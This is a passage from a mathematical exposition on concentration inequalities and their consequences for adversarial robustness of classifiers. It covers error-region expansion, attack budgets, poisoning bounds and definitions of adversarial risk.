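The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 for fair coins, 0.36 for p = 10%, and about 0.04 for p = 1%. Distances scale with its square root, so they stay the same for fair coins and shrink to about a fifth at p = 1%.

The remainder R is Kk³/((p(1 − p))³n²), where K is a constant that Talagrand does not specify. The proof covers distances k from √(8p(1 − p)n ln(1/P(A))) up to p(1 − p)n. (The printed statement has a 4 in place of the 8, but the proof needs α to be at least 1, which requires the 8.) For fixed p and k of order √n, the remainder vanishes as n grows, but slowly. With n = 10,000, p = 1% and a set of probability 1%, k ranges from about 60 to 99, and the remainder is more than 2,000 times K even at the lower end.

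Warnke (2012), in *On the method of typical bounded differences*, gives a version with explicit constants that holds at every distance. If f is a function of biased bits that changes by at most 1 when one bit changes, then

Pr[f − Ef ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t² / (2p(1 − p)n + 2t/3)),

and the same holds below the mean. The improvement comes from the variance. McDiarmid's inequality allows each step of the Doob martingale a variance of 1/4, but a step that depends on one biased bit has a variance of at most p(1 − p). Applied to the distance from a set, in the same two stages as before, Warnke's inequality shows that 99% of inputs lie within 64 changes of any set of probability 1%.

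Warnke shows that the formula also holds for coordinates that aren't bits, with p in place of p(1 − p), if each coordinate has one value that it takes with probability at least 1 − p. The pixels in a scan of a mostly blank page would be an example if they were independent.

Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, start from another refinement, which also holds at every distance and keeps the simple form of McDiarmid's bound. It replaces exp(−2t²/n) with exp(−t²/(ψn)), where

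ψ = (1 − 2p) / ln((1 − p)/p).

At p = 1/2, ψ takes its limiting value of 1/2, which recovers McDiarmid's inequality. At p = 1%, ψ is about 0.213. This refinement follows from Marton's comparison of two random inputs, with a sharper estimate for each coordinate.

| Bound for 10,000 bits with p = 1% and ε = δ = 1% | Changes |
|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 304 |
| McDiarmid with the constant ψ | 199 |
| Talagrand's bound for costs that depend on the values | 121 |
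| Warnke | 64 |
| Needed if the set contains the inputs with the fewest ones | about 46 |

Esposito and colleagues also tried to improve Marton's method by measuring the difference between distributions with Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to informational divergence. They succeeded for sums of independent variables but found a counterexample for the general case. The counterexample starts with n fair coin tosses and, with some fixed probability s, replaces them all with heads. The expected number of changes is sn/2, which grows with n, while the Rényi divergence of any order between 0 and 1 stays bounded. Their improvement does not carry over to error regions because the distance to an arbitrary set is not a sum over coordinates.

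For bits, the cost of a change can also depend on its direction. Suppose changing a 0 to a 1 has cost 0 and changing a 1 to a 0 has cost 1. Let inputs consist of fair bits, and let A be a set that would have probability 1% if each bit were 1 with probability 60%. A theorem by Talagrand implies that 99% of inputs can reach A with at most 22 changes from 1 to 0, regardless of the number of bits. The changes from 0 to 1, which are unlimited, make up for the difference between 50% and 60%. This is the first result in the paper that Talagrand believed could not be proved with martingales.

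### Costs that depend on the input

So far, the costs have been fixed before anyone draws the input. A defender might do better by looking at each input first and then making the coordinates that matter most for that input expensive. To keep this fair, the defender's costs α₁, …, αₙ can't be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 1. The convex distance from x to A is what the adversary has to pay when the defender chooses the costs as well as possible:

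d_T(x, A) = max over α of min over y in A of (the sum of αᵢ over the coordinates where x and y differ).

Massart and Rivoirard (2025), in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*, give Talagrand's convex distance inequality in the form

P(A) · Pr[d_T(X, A) ≥ t] ≤ exp(−t²/4).

Talagrand's convex distance inequality holds for every product distribution, every set A and every distance t ≥ 0, and its bound does not depend on the number of coordinates n. If A has probability 1%, then at least 99% of inputs are within convex distance 6.07 of A.

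The convex distance inequality implies that most inputs are close to A for all choices of α at once. The inequality for fixed costs implies this only for each α separately. The inputs that are far from A can be different for each α, and since there are infinitely many choices, the inequality for fixed costs doesn't rule out that these exceptions together include every input outside A.

A defender who ignores the input and makes all costs equal has to set each one to 1/√n. The cost of reaching A is then the Hamming distance divided by √n, and this can't exceed the convex distance. It follows that

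Pr[d(X, A) ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/(4n)) / P(A),

which is the Hamming bound again with a 4 in the exponent. For 10,000 coordinates and ε = δ = 1%, this gives 607 changes instead of 304. The same factor of 2 limits what a defender can gain from looking at the input. With squared costs that add up to 10,000, the bound on the adversary's cost is 304 if the defender fixes the costs in advance and 607 if the defender adapts them to each input.

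The stronger theorem is worth this loss when only a few coordinates of each input matter and they differ from input to input. Suppose again that each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 1%, and that turning a 1 into a 0 never takes an input out of A. Talagrand calls such sets hereditary, and the set of inputs with few ones is an example. The adversary never needs to change a 0 to get from x into a hereditary set, so we can give each of the m ones in x a cost of 1/√m and every other coordinate a cost of zero. Some member of A is then within √m · d_T(x, A) changes of x. Since 99% of inputs have at most 124 ones, at least 98% of inputs are within 68 changes of a hereditary set of probability 1%. Fixed costs can't achieve this, because the positions of the ones vary from input to input.

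Massart and Rivoirard express the same gain for functions. Let f be a function such that

f(x) − f(y) ≤ the sum of cᵢ(x) over the coordinates where x and y differ,

and let v be the largest value that c₁(x)² + … + cₙ(x)² takes for any x. Then f exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2v)), and the same bound holds below the mean. McDiarmid's inequality takes the largest value of each cᵢ separately and then adds up the squares. If each input is sensitive to a few coordinates, but every coordinate matters for some input, McDiarmid's sum can be n while v stays small.

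Talagrand had proved an earlier version of the inequality for a specialised branch of probability, where other tools gave most of the same results. Its wider use became clear through a problem about packing random items into as few bins as possible, which he was thinking about while supervising a calculus exam.

### Random targets and two proofs

The convex distance has a second description, in which the adversary moves first. Pollard, in *A note on Talagrand's convex hull concentration inequality*, writes it as a minimum over a convex set. In terms of the adversary, this means choosing a target y from A at random, with any probabilities the adversary likes. If y differs from x in coordinate i with probability qᵢ, the most that a defender's costs can make the adversary pay on average is

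√(q₁² + … + qₙ²).

The smallest value the adversary can achieve is d_T(x, A). An adversary with many possible targets can spread the changes thinly over many coordinates, so the defender gains little by concentrating the costs on a few of them.

This description leads to Talagrand's proof. It uses the slice A(ω) and the projection B again, but instead of taking the better of the two routes it mixes them. With probability λ the adversary keeps the last coordinate and draws a target from the slice, and otherwise changes it and draws a target from the projection. The last coordinate then changes with probability at most 1 − λ, and because squaring is a convex operation,

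d_T((x, ω), A)² ≤ (1 − λ)² + λ·d_T(x, A(ω))² + (1 − λ)·d_T(x, B)².

The induction bounds the average of exp(d_T²/4) by 1/P(A), which is slightly stronger than the tail bound. Hölder's inequality separates the terms for the slice and the projection. Write r for P(A(ω))/P(B). For fixed ω, the average over x is at most

(1/P(B)) · r^(−λ) · exp((1 − λ)²/4),

and with the best λ this is no more than (2 − r)/P(B). The mean of r over ω is u = P(A)/P(B), so the full average is at most (2 − u)/P(B). Since u(2 − u) is never more than 1, this is at most 1/P(A).

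Massart and Rivoirard give a shorter proof that resembles the argument for Hamming distance. The convex distance is a function with v = 1, because the defender's best costs at x can serve as the cᵢ(x). Let θ be its mean. The distance is zero on A, so P(A) ≤ exp(−θ²/2), and for t > θ it reaches t with probability at most exp(−(t − θ)²/2). Multiplying the two bounds gives the theorem, because θ² + (t − θ)² is at least t²/2. The difficult part is the inequality for functions, which they take from a later theorem of Marton's. *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (Ledoux, 2019) derives the convex distance inequality from how entropy splits over independent coordinates, but doesn't try for the best constants.

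### Convexity and Euclidean distance

For inputs made of bits, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Consequences of Talagrand's convex-hull distance inequality* identifies the convex distance with the Euclidean distance from x to the convex hull of A, the set of all weighted averages of members of A. The two distances agree because the average of a random target from A differs from xᵢ by exactly qᵢ in coordinate i.

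Take 10,000 fair bits, and let A be the half-cube of inputs with at most 5,000 ones. About a quarter of all inputs have 5,034 ones or more. An input with exactly 5,034 needs 34 changes to reach A, and since each change moves it by 1 in a different direction, its Euclidean distance from A is √34, or about 5.8. The convex hull is much closer. If the adversary picks the 34 ones to change at random, each of the 5,034 ones changes with probability 34/5,034, and the distance to the average target is 34/√5,034, or about 0.48. To get there, the adversary lowers every 1 to about 0.993. (The half-space of all points whose coordinates add up to at most 5,000 is closer still, at 0.34, but reaching it also means pushing the zeros slightly below zero.)

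This matters for a classifier that accepts values between 0 and 1, even though its usual inputs are bits. Suppose its error region is a convex set in n-dimensional space, and a random input lands there with probability ε. Then all but a fraction δ of inputs are within a Euclidean distance of

2 · √(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

of an error. For ε = δ = 1% this is 6.07, whatever n is. For comparison, two random inputs are about 71 apart with 10,000 bits and about 707 apart with a million. *Three Standard Deviations Suffice While One Does Not* (2026) uses the same result for coordinates of −1 and 1. The two values are then twice as far apart, so the bound becomes E exp(dist²/16) ≤ 1/P(K) for a convex set K.

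A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, has a convex error region if the correct label is the same everywhere. There is no general reason to expect a neural network's error region to be convex.

Without convexity, the distance can grow with n. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the members of the half-cube A but right on all the values in between. The adversary then has to reach A itself. A quarter of inputs are at least about 0.34√n changes away, which is a Euclidean distance of about 0.58 times the fourth root of n. That is 5.8 for 10,000 bits, 18 for a million and 58 for a hundred million, while an input at that distance from A stays about 0.48 from the convex hull. The Hamming bound shows that the distance can't grow faster than the fourth root of n. For ε = δ = 1%, at least 99% of inputs are within about 1.74 times the fourth root of n of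 any set containing at least 1% of inputs.

Huang and Tikhomirov (2023), in *On Dimension-Dependent Concentration for Convex Lipschitz Functions in Product Spaces*, describe the same contrast for functions that change by at most 1 per unit of Euclidean distance. On random corners of the cube, such a function can have a variance of order √n, as the distance to the half-cube does. If the function is also convex, it deviates from its median by t with probability at most exp(−ct²), where c does not depend on n. This bound relies on each coordinate having a bounded range. For unbounded coordinates with tails as thin as a normal distribution's, they prove a bound that weakens logarithmically with n and show that some such loss is unavoidable.

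Non-convex sets can expand slowly in Euclidean distance when each coordinate must be either 0 or 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that sets of any shape expand quickly if the coordinates are uniform on the whole interval from 0 to 1. By their inequality, 99% of inputs lie within about 1.86 of any set of probability 1%, in any number of dimensions.

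## Why a classifier with some error has errors near almost every input

The expansion bounds hold for any set of inputs, including a classifier's error region. Mahloujifar and colleagues (AAAI 2019) turned this observation into a general theorem. It covers any space with a distance and a probability distribution, and requires only an upper bound on the concentration function α.

Let a classifier have error region E with probability ε. The theorem has two parts:

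1. If ε > α(b₁), more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error.
2. If also δ ≥ α(b₂), all but a fraction δ of inputs are within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

### The two steps of the proof

The concentration function describes only sets with probability at least one half, and an error region is usually much smaller than that. The proof therefore applies the function to S, the set of inputs more than b₁ away from every error. Suppose S had probability at least one half. Then all but a fraction α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of S. Since the errors have probability ε, which is larger than α(b₁), at least one error would lie within b₁ of a member of S, which contradicts the definition of S. So S has probability below one half, and E_b₁, the b₁-expansion of the error region E, has probability above one half.

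E_b₁ is now large enough for the definition of α to apply. Expanding it by b₂ leaves out inputs with total probability at most α(b₂), which is at most δ. Every input in the expanded set is within b₂ of some input that is within b₁ of an error, so its distance to E is at most b₁ + b₂.

For 10,000 fair coin flips, α(117) is just under 1%. By the theorem, an adversary who can change 117 flips raises any error rate of 1% to more than 50%, and one who can change 234 raises it to 99%. The exact figures for the coin tester are 116 and 233, so the two-step argument gives nearly exact bounds if the concentration function is known exactly.

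Mahloujifar and colleagues also adapt the proof to attacks that succeed by changing the classifier's prediction, whether or not the new prediction is wrong.

### Normal Lévy families

The theorem is most useful for spaces in which α shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. A sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, is a normal Lévy family if there are constants k₁ and k₂ such that

α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n).

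Researchers usually scale distances so that two random inputs are about 1 apart. For Hamming distance, they divide by n, so b is the share of coordinates changed. Talagrand's induction bound then shows that product distributions are a normal Lévy family with k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1. Mahloujifar and colleagues list several other such families, including the sphere, Gaussian inputs, the solid cube and ball, and the rotations of n-dimensional space. Random orderings of n items also qualify, although their coordinates are not independent.

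Solving for b₁ and b₂ shows that all but a fraction δ of inputs are within any distance greater than

(√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/δ)) / √(k₂n)

of an error. (The printed theorem has the root of a sum here, √(ln(k₁/ε) + ln(k₁/δ)), but the proof gives the sum of two roots. The difference matters. For Gaussian inputs, the printed version would place 99% of inputs within 3.96 standard deviations of any set of probability 1%, and some sets of that size are up to 4.65 away.)

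Measured as a fraction of the n coordinates, the distance to an error shrinks like 1/√n, so the number of coordinates that must change grows like √n. Papers use both measures, and their results can look contradictory for that reason alone.

### Budgets for independent coordinates

With 10,000 independent coordinates and ε = δ = 1%, the formula for normal Lévy families gives a budget of 461 changes, which is higher than necessary. The bound from McDiarmid's inequality, √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ)), applies to E directly, without first expanding it to measure one half, and gives 304.

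The table shows the formula's results for three common picture sizes, as if the brightness values were independent. The last column gives the corresponding figure for fair bits, calculated using the normal approximation.

| Picture | Coordinates | Changes from 1% error to 99% | Share of coordinates | Changes if coordinates were fair bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 85 | 11% | 65 |
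| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 168 | 5.5% | 129 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 1,180 | 0.8% | about 900 |

The largest picture has 192 times as many values as the smallest, but the adversary needs only about 14 times as many changes. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent, so these numbers illustrate the formula and don't predict what happens to a photograph.

For fair bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated the budgets directly for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 coordinates, and confirmed the values of 1.17√n for 50% error and 2.34√n for 99% error. They also proved larger bounds for every n, 1.52√n and 3.04√n respectively.

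### Targets other than errors

The theorem applies to any event an adversary might want to cause, including a targeted attack, in which the classifier must give one particular label. Suppose a classifier gives this label to 0.1% of inputs with 150,528 independent coordinates. Then 99% of inputs are within about 1,310 changes of receiving the label, compared with about 1,180 for an event of probability 1%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use an argument of this kind to predict that targeted attacks should require only a little more change to the input than untargeted ones. In their experiments on real pictures, the difference was small and shrank as the resolution rose.

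The input can also be a training set, with each labelled example as one coordinate. The examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a product distribution is often more realistic here than for pixels. Suppose a learning algorithm trains on 60,000 examples, and for 1% of training sets the finished model misclassifies a particular photograph. An adversary who can replace 743 examples, or 1.2% of the set, can cause this error for 99% of training sets.

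Attacks on training data are called poisoning. In this version, all the replacement examples have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. But the adversary must see the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. The algorithm must also be deterministic, unless the event depends only on the training data.

### The average number of changes

We can limit the adversary's average number of changes over all inputs instead of setting a fixed limit for each input. The adversary can then make more changes to difficult inputs and fewer to easy ones. The lowest average that lets it cause an error every time is the mean distance from a random input to E, which Mahloujifar and colleagues call the classifier's full robustness.

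The mean distance follows from the adversarial risk. For each budget b = 0, 1, 2, …, take the share of inputs that are still out of reach, and add up these shares. Up to b₁ each share is at most 1 − ε, because the errors themselves need no changes. Beyond b₁, more than half of all inputs are already within reach, so the share is at most α(b − b₁). The mean distance is therefore at most

(1 − ε)b₁ + α(0) + α(1) + α(2) + …

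For the coin tester, with b₁ = 117, this gives 136 changes. The true mean is about 116. For any 10,000 independent coordinates, McDiarmid's inequality gives a corresponding bound of 152.

An adversary might also be satisfied with an error on half of all inputs. It can achieve this with the fewest changes by attacking only the inputs nearest to an error. Against the coin tester, this takes an average of about 38 changes per input, counting the inputs that need no changes and those the adversary ignores.

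### What greater accuracy achieves

As with the coin tester, greater accuracy helps only a little, because the bound on the number of changes an adversary needs depends on the initial error ε only through √ln(1/ε). With 150,528 independent coordinates, reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound for reaching an error from 99% of inputs from about 1,180 changes (0.8% of the coordinates) to about 1,420 (0.9%).

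The bound on the mean distance shows how accurate a robust classifier would have to be. If the average distance to the nearest error is b, then

ε ≤ exp(−2b²/n).

Suppose a designer wants the average distance from an input to the nearest error to be 500 changes when inputs have 10,000 coordinates, or 5% of the coordinates. The initial error can then be at most e^−50, or about 2 × 10⁻²². A tester would need about 5 × 10²¹ random inputs to expect one error at that rate, so no ordinary test could confirm that a classifier meets the requirement. Doubling the distance to 1,000 lowers the permitted error to e^−200, the fourth power of the earlier limit.

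Protecting a classifier against changes to a fixed share of the input gets harder as inputs get larger. The next table gives the highest initial error compatible with each average distance, again for independent coordinates.

| Coordinates | Average distance 1% of the input | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 85% | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3,072 | 54% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 150,528 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻³²⁷ | below 10⁻¹³⁰⁷ |

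Many classifiers meet the requirement for a distance of 5% when inputs are smallest, but for the largest inputs it is so strict that a classifier would in practice have to be perfect on every input that could ever occur.

The requirement is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because scattered errors can be much closer to typical inputs than errors clustered in one region.

### Spheres, Gaussian inputs and curved spaces

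Several related theorems measure distance in other ways. Gilmer and colleagues work with points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and use straight-line distance. They show that a classifier with initial error ε has an average distance to the nearest error of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n.

Of all error regions with the same area on a sphere, a round cap is the farthest on average from a random point. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere starts only about 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. The average distance from a random point to the cap is therefore also about 0.10, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

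Gilmer and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this limit. They trained 60 networks to tell two concentric spheres apart, using three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, its average distance to an error was close to the largest possible for its error rate. So on this task, the networks could not have become much more robust without making fewer errors.

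A simpler network from the same study, trained on a million points, had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors if every coefficient is within a certain range. All 500 ended up in that range when the supply of training points was unlimited, but 325 were outside it after training on a million. For an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.41, less than a third of the distance between two random points.

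Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that most of a classifier's errors are close to inputs it classifies correctly, and this holds for Hamming distance too. If a classifier of inputs with 10,000 independent coordinates is right 99% of the time, all but 0.01% of inputs are within 222 changes of one that it classifies correctly. At least 99% of its errors are therefore this close to a correctly classified input. Most ordinary errors are "adversarial" in this sense, so a defender can't expect to recognise tampering by an error's closeness to a correctly classified input.

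The sphere is a special case, and it isn't clear how well results about it apply to images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images and was at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so a digit classifier could in principle be much more robust at the same error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that expansion on the sphere probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

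For Gaussian inputs, which consist of n independent standard normal numbers, the natural distance is again Euclidean. The worst error region is a half-space, and expanding it from 1% to 99% of the probability takes a distance of 4.65 in any number of dimensions. As n grows, this distance becomes small relative to the length of a typical input, which is about √n.

Fawzi and colleagues use this fact to study pictures that a generator produces from d Gaussian numbers. Suppose that moving the Gaussian numbers by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, a change of size 2L is enough to alter the prediction for over 80% of them. With suitable scaling, a typical picture has length at least √(d − 1), so this change is small relative to the picture when d is large and L is not. The proof needs only the second of the two steps,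 because for each label, the inputs with other labels together already have probability at least one half. An attack counts as a success here if the prediction changes, so the result covers perfect classifiers too. Shafahi and colleagues also cover perfect classifiers, because they measure distance to the boundary of a class.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that different classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures and no label covers more than 49%, then for at least 80% of pictures, some single change of size 2L alters both predictions. This is one possible explanation for why an attack designed for one network often works on another.

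Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, extends these results to curved spaces, with distance measured along the surface. The theorem treats each class of inputs separately and assumes that its distribution satisfies a transportation inequality. Such an inequality limits how far probability has to move to turn the distribution into another one, in terms of the informational divergence between the two. (Marton's proof for Hamming distance rests on a similar comparison.) The inequality contains a number σ, which Dohmatob describes as the natural noise level of the class. If the classifier errs on a fraction ε of the class, the critical distance is

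σ√(2 ln(1/ε)).

As the distance grows past this critical distance, the share of inputs with no error within it falls off like the tail of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At twice the critical distance, the share is at most ε. For example, if a classifier is right on 99% of the class, at most 1% of the class has no error within twice the critical distance.

On a p-dimensional sphere of radius r, σ is r/√(p − 1), and the formula gives the same order of magnitude as the result of Gilmer and colleagues. It also matches McDiarmid's bound for independent coordinates if σ is √n/2, the standard deviation of the number of heads in n fair coin flips.

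The table compares the results for n = 10,000 and an increase in error from 1% to 99%. The figures for fair bits, the sphere and Gaussian inputs apply to the worst error region, and the other two figures are upper bounds.

| Inputs | Distance | Typical distance between two inputs | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any independent coordinates | Coordinates changed | Depends on the distribution | 304 |
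| Fair bits | Coordinates changed | 5,000 | 233 |
| Sphere of radius 1 | Along the surface | 1.57 | 0.047 |
| Gaussian | Euclidean | 141 | 4.65 |
| Curved space with noise level σ | Along the surface | Depends on the space | 6.07σ |

In the three middle rows, the adversary has to cover 3% to 5% of the distance between two typical inputs. With a million coordinates, that share would be about a tenth as large.

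### How large each change can be

Hamming distance ignores the size of each change, so only a coordinate's range limits how much it can change. An adversary never needs a value that the coordinate can't ordinarily take, because excluding errors with such values doesn't alter the probability of the error region. A brightness value that always lies between 100 and 110 can change by at most 10, while one that can be anything from black to white can change by that full range.

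Sometimes an adversary has to make full-size changes to individual pixels. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is black or white with equal probability, and that the classifier and the ground truth both begin by rounding every pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. Suppose also that the classifier errs on the 1% of pictures with the fewest white pixels. Shifting every pixel by a third of the range causes no new errors, because rounding removes the shifts, but turning 116 white pixels black causes an error in a picture with the median number of white pixels.

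Theorems for Euclidean distance don't guarantee small changes in each coordinate either. Take Gaussian inputs and a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all inputs then need an increase of at least 2.33 in that coordinate, and being able to shift all the others doesn't help. (A corollary in Dohmatob's paper puts the necessary shift per coordinate at order 1/√n. This example contradicts it.)

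None of these distances measures what a person would notice. In a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 1,024 pixels, the bound of 168 changed values could mean altering 56 pixels in all three colours or 168 pixels in one colour each. Fawzi and colleagues note that their result doesn't limit how noticeable a change is, and they leave bounds on perceptible change as an open problem.

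## What counts as an adversarial example when the true label can change

The theorem about classifiers guarantees that almost every input x has a misclassified input x′ nearby, but x and x′ may have different correct labels. In the usual illustration, both pictures show a panda and only the network's prediction changes. A picture of a panda can also be a short Hamming distance from a picture of something else. A classifier that labels both pictures "panda" is then wrong about the second because the correct label changed.

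### Three definitions

Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction h(x′) with.

| Definition | Condition on x′ | What the adversary achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The classifier is wrong about x′ |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The classifier changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The classifier's answer is wrong for the original input |

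The theorem uses the error-region definition. The prediction-change definition agrees with it under initial correctness (h(x) = c(x)) and truth proximity (c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within the budget). The corrupted-instance definition agrees with the error-region definition under truth proximity alone.

A perfect classifier has no error region, so its error-region risk is zero for any budget. Its risk can be very different under the corrupted-instance definition. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) considers labels that record whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one bit in the set changes the correct label and therefore a perfect classifier's answer, so its adversarial risk under the corrupted-instance definition is 100% with a budget of one.

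Researchers who measure robustness still mostly use the corrupted-instance definition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which the model predicts the original image's correct label under every permitted change. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines attacks the same way. The practical reason, according to Liu (2026) in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, is that the correct label of an altered input is usually unknown.

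Data may not even determine that label. In another example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every input are equal, and the correct label is a copy of one of them. We can't learn which one from any amount of data, but the two possibilities give different labels once an adversary flips either bit. Averaged over these two possible ground truths, any classifier has an error-region risk of at least 50% when the adversary can flip one bit.

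### A small example

Suppose an alarm should go off whenever the first of three sensors is on, but the classifier triggers it only when all three are on. The ground truth is x₁, and the classifier is x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃. The table gives the number of sensor readings an adversary must change under each definition.

| Input | Correct label | Prediction | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
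|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 1.625 | 1.125 |

If an adversary switches on the first sensor in 011, the input becomes 111 and the classifier's answer changes from 0 to 1. This is a success under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, even though 1 is the correct answer for 111. If the adversary switches on the first sensor in 010, the input becomes 110 and the classifier still answers 0. This is not a success under either definition, even though 0 is now wrong because the alarm should ring.

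### Longer conjunctions

Both rules in the example are monotone conjunctions, which give the label 1 exactly when every bit in some set is 1. Diochnos and colleagues calculated how robust such a classifier is when the input bits are fair and independent. Let k be the number of bits the classifier requires to be 1, and r the number the ground truth requires. If the two rules differ, the results are as follows.

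| Definition | Average number of changes needed | Budget that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | Between min(k, r)/16 and min(k, r) + 1 | min(k, r) + 1 |
| Prediction change | k/2 + 2^−k | k |
| Corrupted instance | Between k/4 and k + 1/2 | k |

They also give formulas for the adversarial risk with a budget b of at least 1. Under the prediction-change definition, it is the probability that at most b of the classifier's k bits are 0:

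2^−k · (C(k, 0) + … + C(k, b)),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of k. For the corrupted-instance definition, let w be the number of bits that only the classifier requires and u the number that only the ground truth requires. If b is less than w, the risk is

2^−r + 2^−k · [C(k, 0) + … + C(k, b) − 2^−u · (C(w, 0) + … + C(w, b))].

In the alarm example, this gives 5/8 for a budget of one. When b is at least w, the formula is the same as for prediction change. Under the error-region definition, if the two rules share m bits and b is at most m/2, the risk is at least ε · (C(m, 0) + … + C(m, b)).

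These formulas can give very different risks for the same classifier. Suppose the ground truth requires 20 bits and the classifier requires those 20 and 80 others. Its initial error is about one in a million. With a budget of 10 bit flips, the adversarial risk is 59% under the error-region definition, still about one in a million under the corrupted-instance definition, and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ under the prediction-change definition. Within this budget, an adversary can often turn on the 20 bits that make the true label 1, but can rarely turn on all 100 bits that the classifier requires to output 1.

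A standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, can produce this classifier. It starts with the conjunction of all the bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some training example with label 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit inputs with 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each of 30 ground-truth sizes. When the ground truth required r bits, with r at least 20 but below 100, the training set almost never contained an example with label 1, so FIND-S dropped nothing. An adversary then had to change about 50 bits on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about r/2 under the error-region definition, which is 10 bits when r is 20. When the ground truth required at most eight bits, FIND-S found it exactly. No adversary could then cause an error, although changing about four bits was enough to alter the prediction when r was 8.

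The second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolution as a form of learning. It adds, removes or swaps one bit at a time and keeps changes that improve its measured accuracy. With the settings in these experiments, it never used more than eight bits. For ground truths of 20 to 99 bits, all three definitions gave nearly the same average, about four changes. The definitions therefore differ most when a classifier requires many more bits than the ground truth does.

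Gourdeau and colleagues prove that under the error-region definition, no algorithm can robustly learn all monotone conjunctions of fair bits from a polynomial number of random examples if the adversary's budget grows faster than log n. Positive examples of long conjunctions are rare, so two long conjunctions with no bits in common will probably both label every training example 0, but an adversary can easily find inputs on which they disagree.

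### The correct label is unstable too

Concentration applies to every labelling of the inputs, including the correct one. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if no label covers nearly all inputs, then almost every input is close to one with a different label. They divide the labels into two groups, each with non-negligible probability. By concentration, almost every input is close to inputs from both groups, so it is close to one whose label differs from its own. They state the result for a classifier's predictions, but the same proof works for the true labels.

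Suppose each input is a string of 10,000 independent fair bits and has one of two equally likely correct labels. By Harper's theorem, at least half of the inputs in each class are within about 34 bit flips of the other class, and at least 99% are within about 129. If the coordinates are independent but not fair bits, McDiarmid's inequality gives distances of about 142 and 222 changes. With fair bits, an adversary may need 116 flips to raise a classifier's error from 1% to 50%, and that many flips can change the correct label of about 98% of the inputs in each class.

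So truth proximity fails for most inputs at the distances the theorem requires, unless one label is correct almost everywhere, as it was for the coin tester. A gap between the classes can't prevent this, because when coordinates are independent, any combination of possible values can occur. You can therefore turn a member of one class into a member of another by changing one coordinate at a time, and every input along the way is possible. At some step, a single change must alter the correct label.

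This makes the corrupted-instance definition a poor fit for independent coordinates. Suppose the correct label of 10,000 coin flips is "heads" if heads are in the majority and "tails" otherwise. If the adversary can change up to 34 flips, even a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of about 50%, no better than a classifier that always answers "heads". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the adversary can change the entire input. A constant function then has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the ground truth itself has the lowest error-region risk.

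The error-region definition has a different problem, which is that it can count errors whose correct label differs from that of the original input. Suppose a classifier outputs "heads" only if there are at least 5,002 heads, when 5,001 would be a majority. It errs on sequences with exactly 5,001 heads, which make up about 0.8% of the total. From a sequence with 4,970 heads, an adversary has to turn 31 tails into heads to cause an error. This changes the correct label to "heads" while the classifier still outputs "tails". Turning one more tail into heads makes the classifier output "heads" too, which is correct. The classifier makes no mistakes on sequences without a majority of heads, so any error an adversary can reach from one of them has a different correct label.

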